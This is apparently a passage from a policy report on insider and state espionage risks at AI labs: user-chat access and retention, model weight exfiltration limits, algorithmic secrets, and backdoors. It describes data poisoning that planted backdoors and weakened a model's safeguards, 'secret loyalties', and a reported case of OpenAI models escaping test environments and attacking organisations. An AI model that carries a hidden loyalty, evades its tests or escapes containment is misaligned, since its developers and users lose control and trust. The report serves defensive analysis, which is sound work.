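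xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff to get at trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file again, because xAI had not described wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. So even the claim that a rival company wanted the files failed at that stage, and nobody in the dispute has alleged that a government did.

To a security team, an engineer who copies files before moving to a competitor looks much like Ding in his first weeks of copying. Both use legitimate access to copy files to personal storage without disclosing their plans. A lab that watches for such copying can catch both without first working out the motive. The motive matters more after the files are taken. A court order can stop someone in California from using a rival's files, but it has little effect once the files and the person are in a country whose government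 wants to keep them.

### Applicants with false identities

All of these employees worked under their own names, but Anthropic has also warned investors, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about job applicants who use false identities. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any such applicant was hired. It does show that an AI lab lists candidate placement, which RAND described in general terms, among its own risks.

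North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, mostly to earn wages for the government. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The company noticed only when the new employee began loading malware onto a company laptop.

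The aim in most such cases is to earn a salary rather than to steal the employer's secrets. That is little comfort to a lab, because a worker placed for the wages still has the access that comes with the job, and the government can change the worker's instructions when it learns who the employer is. North Korea might struggle to use algorithmic secrets itself, but it could offer them to a state with more chips.

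### What governments want from a platform and from a lab

A US attorney said that Saudi agents had mined Twitter's systems for personal information about known critics "and thousands of other Twitter users" (Burnson, 2019, *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot*). The Saudi government wanted power over people and had no apparent interest in how Twitter's software worked.

Lab secrets appeal to governments for more varied reasons. Ding's files had both technical and commercial value. With enough money and chips, China could use them to build better AI data centres, and his company could sell what Google had spent years developing. The recordings at OpenAI, if they contained what prosecutors describe, revealed plans. A government negotiating with OpenAI might want to know what the company had said to another government, or how badly it wanted a deal.

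More states can use a phone number than a chip design. A company's plans fall somewhere in between, because a country can understand a negotiating position without a research team and needs only some business with the company or its home government to use it. A lab therefore has to worry about more states than the two or three that could plausibly train a frontier model. Saudi Arabia, on the available evidence, is not one of those two or three, but it has an AI programme, money and a reason to deal with American developers.

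Saudi Arabia also illustrates that one government can want both information about its critics and AI expertise. It paid for critics' details between 2014 and 2015, and a decade later a member of its royal family was trying to hire an AI engineer. A chatbot company holds both conversations that could identify critics and research that could help a national AI industry. A government with an inside contact for one may be tempted to use that person to get the other.

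The motives also affect whether the government wants the insider to stay in the job. A government that wants account data needs someone who stays, because it may later want data on other users. After Abouammo left Twitter, he could only press former colleagues for favours, and his contact relied on Alzabarah instead. If the government wants technical knowledge instead, it may gain most when the employee leaves, taking that knowledge along to apply it. The royal's reported messages to the OpenAI engineer were about coming home, and Ding was building a company in China while still on Google's payroll. Labs therefore have reason to treat a planned departure as a period of higher risk, whereas a platform might see it mainly as the end of someone's access.

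A government can also get much of that gain legally, by hiring an engineer away and benefiting from their general skill and judgement, provided the engineer leaves the employer's secrets behind. No government could have lawfully obtained @mujtahidd's phone number by hiring Alzabarah away. So lawful recruitment is harder to tell apart from an insider operation at an AI lab than at a social media firm, for the employer and perhaps sometimes for the employee.

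### Whether high pay protects a lab

The court ordered Abouammo to forfeit about $242,000 in bribes, which he had received as two $100,000 wire transfers and a watch. AI labs often pay far more than Twitter paid a partnerships manager, so the same offer should tempt fewer of their staff, because people with more money have less need of a bribe and more to lose from taking one. The OpenAI engineer, for example, had to put up $500,000 himself towards his bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

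A state can still afford a larger bribe. On RAND's scale, several million dollars for one well-placed engineer would fit the budget of a leading agency's standard operation and be a tiny fraction of the budget for a top-priority one. High pay will price out some smaller intelligence services and most criminals, but probably not the governments that want frontier AI most.

A former xAI engineer had just sold shares for about $7 million when, according to xAI, he took files from the company. This is a single unproven allegation, but it fits a common observation about workplace theft. People often take what they helped make because they feel it is partly theirs or because it might help in their next job, and a higher salary does not remove either reason.

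Stock that vests over several years gives an employee a financial reason to behave, because dismissal usually means losing whatever has not vested. It also kept the OpenAI engineer at the company. By his own reported account, he was waiting for his shares before he would consider leaving, and meanwhile he was in regular contact with someone who wanted to hire him. That is worse for security than a prompt resignation.

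The bigger weakness in relying on pay is that, instead of a bribe, a government can offer an employee a senior job, money for a start-up, a laboratory or a position of honour in their home country. These offers are legal, and a recruiter can make most of them openly. Twitter's rule that staff hand back any gift above $100 covered the Hublot watch, but would not have covered a conversation about running a national AI project. A lab can hardly forbid its staff to discuss other jobs, because it would lose good people to companies that allowed it.

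A lab can ask employees to disclose outside roles and investments. Ding would have had to reveal his two companies or lie about them, and a lie is easier to act on than an ambiguous download. The OpenAI engineer was a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, according to CNBC's account in Bot Mutiny. Many engineers advise or invest in start-ups, so such a role proves nothing by itself. But a security team that knew about it could have asked a few questions before deciding his access.

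### Money, career, loyalty and pressure in the cases

| Insider | What the person stood to gain | Evidence of a government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Cash and a watch | A jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | A secure post in Saudi Arabia, recognition and help for his family | Prosecutors charged him as a Saudi agent; he has not stood trial |
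| Xinjiang Jin, Zoom | Unclear | Prosecutors accuse him of working with Chinese officials; he has not stood trial |
| OpenAI engineer | Possibly a job in a Saudi AI venture | Contact with a Saudi royal, but no charge of acting for Saudi Arabia |
| Linwei Ding, Google | A senior post, his own company and state support | A jury found that he meant to benefit China's government; no proof that it instructed him |
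| Former xAI engineer | A job at OpenAI | None |

Career motives come up more often than money. All three AI cases involved a next job or a new company, and Alzabarah also wanted a permanent position more than a payment. Money mattered to everyone to some degree, since a chief technology officer draws a salary and a founder owns shares, but only Abouammo seems to have taken cash for particular favours. Ding was offered about $14,800 a month, or less than $180,000 a year, which is not a large salary for a Silicon Valley engineer. The title, the shares and the chance to run his own company were probably worth more to him.

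Loyalty is much harder to judge. Ding wrote that he would help China catch up, but he wrote it in an application for Chinese government support, where anyone would say so. The OpenAI engineer's "100" may have expressed real attachment to Saudi Arabia or simple politeness to a powerful contact. Alzabarah's private notes are better evidence because he had no audience to please, but even they mix pride in the work with complaints about credit and worry about his father. People's reasons are often mixed, and a government can recruit someone who is ambitious and a little homesick even if that person doesn't believe in its cause.

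These cases offer less evidence of pressure than of any other motive. Jin lived under the government he allegedly served, and Abouammo spoke of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts, though he was talking about persistent requests and was being paid. Nothing public suggests that anyone threatened Ding, the OpenAI engineer or the former xAI engineer. But a threat to a relative would happen abroad, perhaps in a single conversation, and would leave no bank transfer or job contract for an American investigator to find. The absence of such threats from the court papers is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

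These motives call for different precautions. A company might notice unexplained wealth, or learn about a second job through disclosure, but neither helps with an employee who fears for a parent's safety. That employee needs someone at the lab to tell, and confidence that telling will not lead to dismissal. A programme designed entirely around greed would have prepared a lab for Abouammo and for hardly anyone else in the table.

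### What so few cases can support

Six people at five companies are too few to estimate how common such operations are or which motive is most frequent. Juries have convicted only two of them, Abouammo and Ding. The OpenAI case could look different after a trial, and the claims against the former xAI engineer come from a company in a bitter commercial dispute with his next employer.

These are also only the cases that came to light, several of them because somebody took a large risk. Ding presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The OpenAI engineer allegedly relied on a physical device that staff could find by chance, and left another in a bag with his identity card. An employee who memorised a training method, waited a year and explained it to a new employer abroad would probably never appear in a list like this. The known cases may therefore over-represent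 careless people and material that leaves a trace.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because American prosecutors investigate with particular countries in mind and companies can dismiss a suspect quietly instead of calling the FBI. The presence of Saudi and Chinese nationals in these cases is therefore a poor basis for judging how risky any group of employees is, a question that also comes up in the debate about hiring foreign nationals.

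## Access to user conversations

Nobody has publicly identified a state-directed insider who read users' chatbot conversations, at OpenAI or anywhere else. This is only limited reassurance, because such cases can take years to become public. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and prosecutors charged him almost four years later, so a case that began at a chatbot company this year might not become public until 2030. The AI companies' policies give a fair idea of who could read users' chats.

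### From the chat window to storage

Anthropic's storage system is the best documented. According to ZenML's *Petabyte-Scale Data Infrastructure for Constitutional AI with Purpose-Built Security and Retention* (2026), a write-up of a presentation about the system, one service compresses each message to Claude together with Claude's answer and encrypts the pair with a key used for nothing else. The system then derives a separate key for each purpose that might require someone to read the text, such as abuse review, research or customer service. These keys can expire on different dates. Once the last one has expired, nobody can read the text, but the encrypted data stays on disk until it is reached by a clean-up program that takes about 35 days to work through the whole store.

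Each time someone decrypts a conversation, the system adds an entry to an audit log. This is much better than a lookup tool with forgotten permissions, but an employee with a valid key can still read the conversation. Engineers also maintain the code that issues keys and writes the log, so the protection depends partly on colleagues checking each other's changes.

### Which employees may read it

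OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers read content for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping users and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Users can opt out of the last. OpenAI says it logs all access. Anthropic's written policy is stricter. By default, its employees cannot read consumer chats unless the user shares them as feedback or the company needs to read them to enforce its usage policy.

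In practice, access depends on the job:

- **Support staff** at OpenAI may open a chat when a user asks for help. Anthropic's two exceptions do not mention support, although ZenML lists a customer service key.
- **Abuse investigators** have the broadest reason to read chats that the user never meant to share. At Anthropic, only designated members of the Trust & Safety team may do this.
- **Safety researchers** may work with flagged conversations, which Anthropic can use to improve its internal safety models even if the user has refused ordinary training.
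- **Engineers** at OpenAI may need to see content to fix a fault. Alzabarah's job at Twitter was also to keep the service running.
- **Contractors** review chats for Google and label data for OpenAI. Google removes the connection to the user's account before it sends them anything.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a lab's staff have accessed a user's conversations. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, publicly questioned whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to an OpenAI proof. OpenAI said that its researchers had not seen the work and that nobody had accessed specific user data, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*. Thom called the answer he got misleading. Anthropic offers eligible organisations, but not individual users, a log of access to their data, which could help settle such a dispute.

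### How long the companies keep it

| Service | Ordinary chats | Chats kept for longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Content or accounts banned for breaking the rules, with no fixed limit; anything under a legal order |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7; feedback 5 years; de-identified training copies up to 5 years if the user allows training |
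| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely; temporary chats 72 hours | Chats read by human reviewers up to 3 years, separated from the account |

These are the consumer terms in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. All three companies may keep material longer if the law requires it. For businesses that use Claude through its programming interface (API), Anthropic automatically deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

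For consumers, the 30-day period starts only when they delete a chat, and many people never do. A court can also suspend deletion or give access to people the user never expected to read the conversations. During the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. The order ended in September 2025, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company kept some data from April to September 2025 after that, which only a small legal and security team could open. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, according to the blog post *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*.

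### What a chat history adds to an account record

A chatbot account contains most of what Binasaker wanted from Twitter. OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, IP address, device and approximate location. If the user agrees, it also collects their precise location and the phone's address book. The data Google collects includes home and work addresses from the user's Google account and, depending on the phone's permissions, call and message logs.

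At Twitter, the Saudi government learned from those details who had written posts it had already read. A chat history also contains things the government has not read, such as a journalist's notes on a source, a question about a diagnosis, a draft speech, or a political argument the user would never have in public. It may reveal plans before anyone has acted on them.

In an invented example, a former town clerk runs an anonymous account that mocks the governor of her home province. She flees to Leipzig and asks a chatbot to help with her asylum statement. She has never posted under her real name, and she registered for the chatbot with an email address that doesn't contain it. But to show why she is in danger, she has to explain that the anonymous account is hers.

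| Field | What it holds in her case | What a government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone number | A nameless address and a German mobile number | A lead to follow elsewhere |
| Payment details | The name on her bank card | Her real name, if she pays for the service |
| IP address and device | A home connection in Leipzig | Her city, and perhaps her street with help from the internet provider |
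| Messages | Her full name, her arrest and the anonymous account | Who she is, and that she wrote the posts |
| Uploaded files | Her passport and a doctor's letter | Confirmation, a photograph and her injuries |
| Later chats | Her brother's job, her lawyer's name and the hearing date | Whom to pressure, and where she will be |

An insider's search would depend on what the government already knows. If it suspects the clerk and has her email address or phone number, the insider can look up one account, much as Abouammo did. But chatbot accounts, unlike Twitter accounts, have no public name that a handler can pass on. If the government knows only the name of the anonymous account, the insider has to search other people's messages for that name.

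Searching conversations by their content is much harder. Anthropic's store mostly retrieves records by identification number, and ZenML says that naively scanning everything could take weeks or months. A text search would also have to decrypt each record, which should leave an enormous trail in the audit log. Other tools may make searching easier. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were producing political content for a covert campaign (PC Gamer, 2026). To find such a cluster, investigators presumably need a way to connect accounts by what their users write or do. A government looking for the clerk would want one of those investigators far more than someone in support.

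It could also identify the wrong person, because people use chatbots to write fiction and to draft letters for relatives. An insider who found the clerk's statement in her cousin's account might lead the government to pursue the cousin.

### Flags and suspensions

Prosecutors accuse Zoom's liaison in China of closing critics' meetings and passing on their data. Chatbot companies have similar powers over accounts. An insider could suspend the clerk's account a week before her hearing, cutting her off from her drafts and uploaded documents, and she would probably assume she had broken a rule.

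Falsely flagging a conversation could do more damage. At Anthropic, a flag can extend the retention of a deleted conversation from 30 days to two years and give a reviewer a legitimate reason to open it. Anthropic describes its flags as automated, and it is unclear whether an employee can also add one by hand. If so, that employee could create a pretext for reading a chat. Even without any tampering, the system might flag an asylum statement that describes torture.

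An insider could also have a flag passed outside the company without copying any conversations. OpenAI's privacy policy permits it to share a user's data with government authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the user has violated its terms or the law. The insider might persuade colleagues that the clerk was planning violence and let them make the referral in good faith. An insider could similarly protect a government's own operators without copying conversations, by clearing flags on them or warning them that a ban was coming.

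### When an insider is easier than a warrant or a hack

A government can openly ask the company for user conversations. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent from US authorities before it hands over the content of chats, and a subpoena or court order for account details. Foreign governments usually have to go through a treaty or a similar government-to-government channel, though OpenAI sometimes accepts foreign legal process directly if doing so is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. It notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional.

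Legal requests for user content are becoming more common. OpenAI received 75 between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them. In the next six months it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received only two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. Emergency requests, which Saudi Arabia used successfully at Twitter, seem less likely to succeed. OpenAI disclosed data in one of the ten it received in late 2025.

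Hacking is another way to seek access to user conversations. In 2024 a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user seeking support and emailed malware to OpenAI staff, but the company's filters blocked the emails, Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken some users' profile details, but no chats, from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. In April 2026 OpenAI responded to a North Korea-linked group's attack on Axios, a tool that OpenAI's developers used. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Axios Breach Did Not Affect User Data*.

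If a government already knows its target's email address, it may find it easiest to trick her into giving up her password and then read the chat history from her own account. The US government can get valid warrants, so it will seldom need an insider at an American lab. A foreign government pursuing a peaceful critic has no case that a US court is likely to accept, and a formal request could alert her. An insider makes most sense for that government when her devices are well protected, or when it doesn't yet know who she is. In the second case, a warrant for a named account or a stolen password is little use, and an insider can help only if he has one of the few jobs that allow a search across many accounts.

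### What the protections leave exposed

Under a zero-retention contract, the company does not store prompts or answers, so an insider can't retrieve past conversations. But these contracts are for businesses, and the clerk has a consumer account. If she used a legal-aid charity's tool built on such a contract, the AI company would have no history of her chats, but the charity might have all of it.

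Even businesses lost some of this protection in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including for customers that had zero-retention contracts. Many companies in regulated industries found this difficult. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and restored zero retention on two of the models for eligible customers until the replacement was ready. The replacement lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems send warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's reviewers. OpenAI has described similar technology, according to The Stack. Storing records with customers greatly reduces what an insider at the lab can read, but it makes an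 insider at a customer, such as a bank or law firm, more useful to a state.

Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen disk, and separate keys stop employees from reading chats their job doesn't involve. But encryption offers little protection against an authorised reviewer working for a government. A messaging app can carry text that only the sender and recipient can read, but a chatbot has to process the text to answer it.

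Pseudonymised review, in which the reviewer sees a chat without the account details, would have prevented most of Alzabarah's lookups, because he wanted those details. It protects the clerk much less, because her name is in the first line of her statement. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data before training on it. A good filter might remove her name and passport number, but her village, the date of her arrest and her brother's job could still identify her to officials who have the police file. Separating chats from accounts also has a drawback at Google, where reviewed chats stay in storage for up to three years even if the user deletes everything, because they are no longer connected to the account.

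### Investigators want the same logs

Labs could reduce this risk by keeping less user data, but Anthropic has a serious reason for retaining more. Someone trying to break a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different prompts that each look harmless alone. A company may also be able to detect state espionage campaigns only by comparing requests across accounts and over time. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that the FBI used chatbot prompts in its case against the engineer.

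So a company that erased every conversation immediately would protect the clerk from an insider, but it would also make it harder to catch people working for the government that is looking for her. Thirty days is a compromise, and people running a long campaign could outlast it. Companies have less reason to limit how long they keep the separate record of which employee opened which account and when. That record need not contain any of the conversation, so they can keep it for years after the chat is gone. The FBI relied on this kind of record to trace Alzabarah's lookups.

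## Access to model weights and algorithmic secrets

A lab can reduce the risk to its users by deleting old conversations, but it can't delete the weights of a model it still offers or the training methods its researchers need every day. Twitter's experience is a weaker guide to protecting weights and training methods than to protecting user data, because the insiders at Twitter wanted only short records about particular people.

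### Where the weights sit and who can reach them

During training, a model's weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software regularly saves complete copies so that a fault does not waste weeks of work. When training ends, the lab loads copies onto the servers that answer users, and researchers keep others for testing and further training. Some of these machines belong to other companies. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, so the people who run those data centres are also a potential insider risk.

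At the lab, the people closest to the weights are the researchers who run training jobs, the engineers who make the finished model faster and cheaper to run, and the administrators of the storage and computing clusters. Most other staff can use the model without being able to copy it. As RAND points out, few tasks require permission to read all the weights, so a lab can give people an interface that runs the model without revealing them. In 2024, RAND urged labs to keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them.

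In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to end permanent access to its model weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get approval, and the access would expire. Alzabarah, by contrast, may have been able to open Twitter users' records only because nobody had removed an old permission.

### What size does for the defender

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, like a good home broadband line, would take about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

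| Material | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Records on 6,000 accounts, at 500 bytes each | 3 megabytes | A quarter of a second | 24 seconds |
| A page of research notes | 3 kilobytes | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Alzabarah allegedly looked up about 6,000 users. A limit on outbound data transfer strict enough to delay the theft of model weights by six months would have delayed him by less than 30 seconds.

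Anthropic had introduced such limits by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company restricts how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights, and that its security systems can block traffic that looks like theft. The limit works if stealing the weights takes longer than detecting the theft. If a security team needed a week to notice a transfer at 1 megabit per second, the thief would by then have about 76 gigabytes, or less than 4% of the file, which is too little to run the model. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

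The 185-day estimate is optimistic because developers often compress models to run them more cheaply. At half a byte per parameter, the same model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, which would take 46 days. A lab therefore has to base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

The lab also has to send answers to its customers. A hypothetical chatbot service that writes 10 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, sends out 40 gigabytes of text, or nearly 4 megabits per second on average. A flat cap of 1 megabit per second would shut the service down. The lab needs one rule for answers and another for all other outgoing data, plus exceptions for days when it moves a new model to another data centre.

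One alternative is to cut the most sensitive systems off from the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its staff, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. Neither isolation nor outbound limits would stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. In October Anthropic, which was building more data centres of its own, also added their physical security to its goals.

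### What the labs say they have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail. In 2025 it counted more than 100 security controls around its weights, and in February 2026 it described ten of the more notable ones. Employees' devices run only approved software, for example, and people with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour. The system also refuses requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

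These measures are better at stopping an outsider who has stolen an employee's password than at stopping the employee. An insider already has the approved laptop and the hardware key, and works from the approved location. Limits on outbound data and a requirement for a second person's approval do more against insiders, because they apply to all staff, honest or not.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Those are the employees a government would most want to recruit. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that the company meets even its narrower commitment, which covers corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic withholds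 some details of its defences for security reasons.

In June 2024, OpenAI described its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research weights, and the research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. The address restriction limits where data can go, unlike Anthropic's limits on how fast it moves. OpenAI did not rate these controls on RAND's scale.

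Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends that developers reach SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google did not say that it had reached these levels.

Anthropic recommends SL4 for more dangerous models but has not promised to meet it either. Under its earlier policy, the company would have had to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that paused alone might fall behind. The argument is plausible, but it makes the lab's security partly dependent on its competitors. Anthropic does plan a large hardening effort on its own, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements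 by July 2027.

### OpenAI's shared repository

Limits on outbound data would not stop someone from leaving with an algorithmic secret in their head. RAND points out that far more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to cut costs. A lab can hardly stop people from leaving with what they know, so its main protection is to control who learns it.

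A Reuters investigation published in November 2026 reported that many OpenAI employees could learn about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and in Slack, a workplace chat program. The investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices.

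Some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued to senior leaders and the board that foreign governments could get sensitive technical information relatively easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Shared repositories are common in the software industry because they let an engineer see how the parts fit together and fix a fault without asking another team for permission. OpenAI's repository was so dense and complicated that a would-be thief might have struggled to find anything in it. That offered some protection when a person had to read through it, but an AI agent can now search the whole repository and explain what it finds. A lab can't treat every such search as suspicious, because its engineers use agents the same way for ordinary work.

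According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder allegedly used an internal AI tool to find material about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Such a tool can combine information from files that individually reveal little, so a lab that sets permissions file by file may reveal more than it realises.

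Outsiders can exploit the same breadth of access. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers at the security start-up Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached the company's internal repository in less than 72 hours. They used employees' accounts, whose AI coding tools could reach the code, and stopped without reading any of it. An intruder who controls an employee's agent can see much the same material as the employee, which makes it harder to say who an insider is.

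OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Even without the weights and the latest training recipe, a careful reader can learn a lot from a repository about how a lab prepares data, runs its clusters and tests its models. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, an insider with ordinary code access would not get a finished model or the means to reproduce one.

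The dispute is also about speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict over a different risk. Two employees told executives that the company was not securing its models well enough during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release date. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

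OpenAI has since assigned more people to security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the company announced in November that outside researchers would join a security sprint.

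### What a stolen method is worth

The value of this knowledge depends on how quickly methods improve. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose roughly threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, put the annual gain at about sixfold. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses a threefold gain as an example of a normal year, not as a measurement.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the head start that stolen secrets could provide. If a country's developers are a year behind the leading lab and an insider gives them everything the lab has learned in that year, their existing chips would do the work of three to six times as many. If they are only six months behind, the multiple would be about 1.7 to 2.4. These are upper bounds for a single theft, because no engineer knows everything and the thieves would have to make the methods work on their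 own equipment.

The average may also mislead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to a few changes that help more as computing power grows. The largest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the secrets of 2026 are similar, a state with a modest cluster would gain much less from them than the yearly figures suggest, and China would gain much more than Saudi Arabia.

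### How long stolen material stays useful

Stolen weights or methods cause damage later than a critic's stolen personal details do, and that damage is harder to trace to a particular theft.

| | User conversations | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government needs to use them | A way to reach the person or their family | Enough computers, and engineers to run the model | A research team and a training cluster |
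| Earliest use | The same day | Days or weeks, if the computers are ready | Often the next training run, months away |
| What lowers their value | Very little | Newer models, above all free ones | Publication, or rediscovery by others |
| What the lab can do afterwards | Warn the user | Warn governments and release something better | Sue, where a court can enforce the order |

The same algorithmic improvements that make secrets valuable also make it cheaper to train a model that matches a stolen one. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $67 million to match after one year and $22 million after two. If it falls sixfold, matching the model would cost about $33 million after one year and under $6 million after two. These figures leave out costs other than computing, but they show how fast a stolen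 model's commercial advantage could shrink.

A stolen model keeps its capabilities even as its price falls. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after three newer models have overtaken it. A government that wanted the weights to compete with American companies would find them out of date fairly soon, but one that wanted a model without safeguards could keep using them for years.

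Secrets can lose their value even faster, though it is hard to predict when. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and described how it was trained in a paper. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. Still, the case suggests that a method may stay exclusive for only a few months.

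People who argue for strong security around weights often say that the theft of weights cannot be undone. RAND wrote in 2024 that one, and perhaps two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

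Neither company could recall the files, so in that sense the claim is right. A lab can cancel a stolen password, but it can't alter or switch off a model in someone else's data centre. A state would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so there would be fewer copies, but the lab would be no more able to delete them.

The advantage from stealing a model is less permanent than a critic's loss of anonymity, which she can't undo by changing her phone number. After Meta gave away a better model, Llama 2, in July 2023, few people had much reason to want the leaked one. If a state stole a model, governments could try to limit its supply of chips, and software companies could hurry to fix the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding. All of this depends on the lab knowing about the theft.

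### Changing a model instead of copying it

An insider who alters a model does not have to take anything out of the lab, so the size of the weights does not protect against this. IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it useful to the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to find because labs constantly measure their models' performance.

The crudest form of subversion is giving the model a political slant, which ordinary tests should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular cue. The most worrying form is a secret loyalty, which would lead the model to pursue the attacker's aims in many situations without a cue. IAPS judged in 2026 that models did not yet have the awareness and independence this requires, but might soon.

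A model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no suspicious line of code for a colleague to spot. IAPS cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with just 250 malicious documents. The number needed did not grow with the model, so the malicious documents made up a smaller share of the training data for larger models. But the planted behaviour was simple, with the models producing gibberish when given a cue, and even the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about secret loyalties, though it is good evidence that small amounts of bad data can matter.

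An attacker does not always need an insider. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became part of DeepSeek R1's training data, and users could then bypass some of the model's safeguards. An insider, however, would know which data the lab filters out and what it tests for.

The platform cases contain nothing very close to a hidden change in a model, which could spread to every bank or ministry that uses the model. When Zoom's liaison in China allegedly had meetings closed, the hosts knew at once that something had gone wrong. A Twitter engineer could perhaps have tampered with the ranking of posts, but colleagues could have found the change in the code and reversed it. In a fictional scenario by IAPS, by contrast, a developer takes nine months to discover that its coding model has been adding subtle weaknesses to customers' software,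 and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

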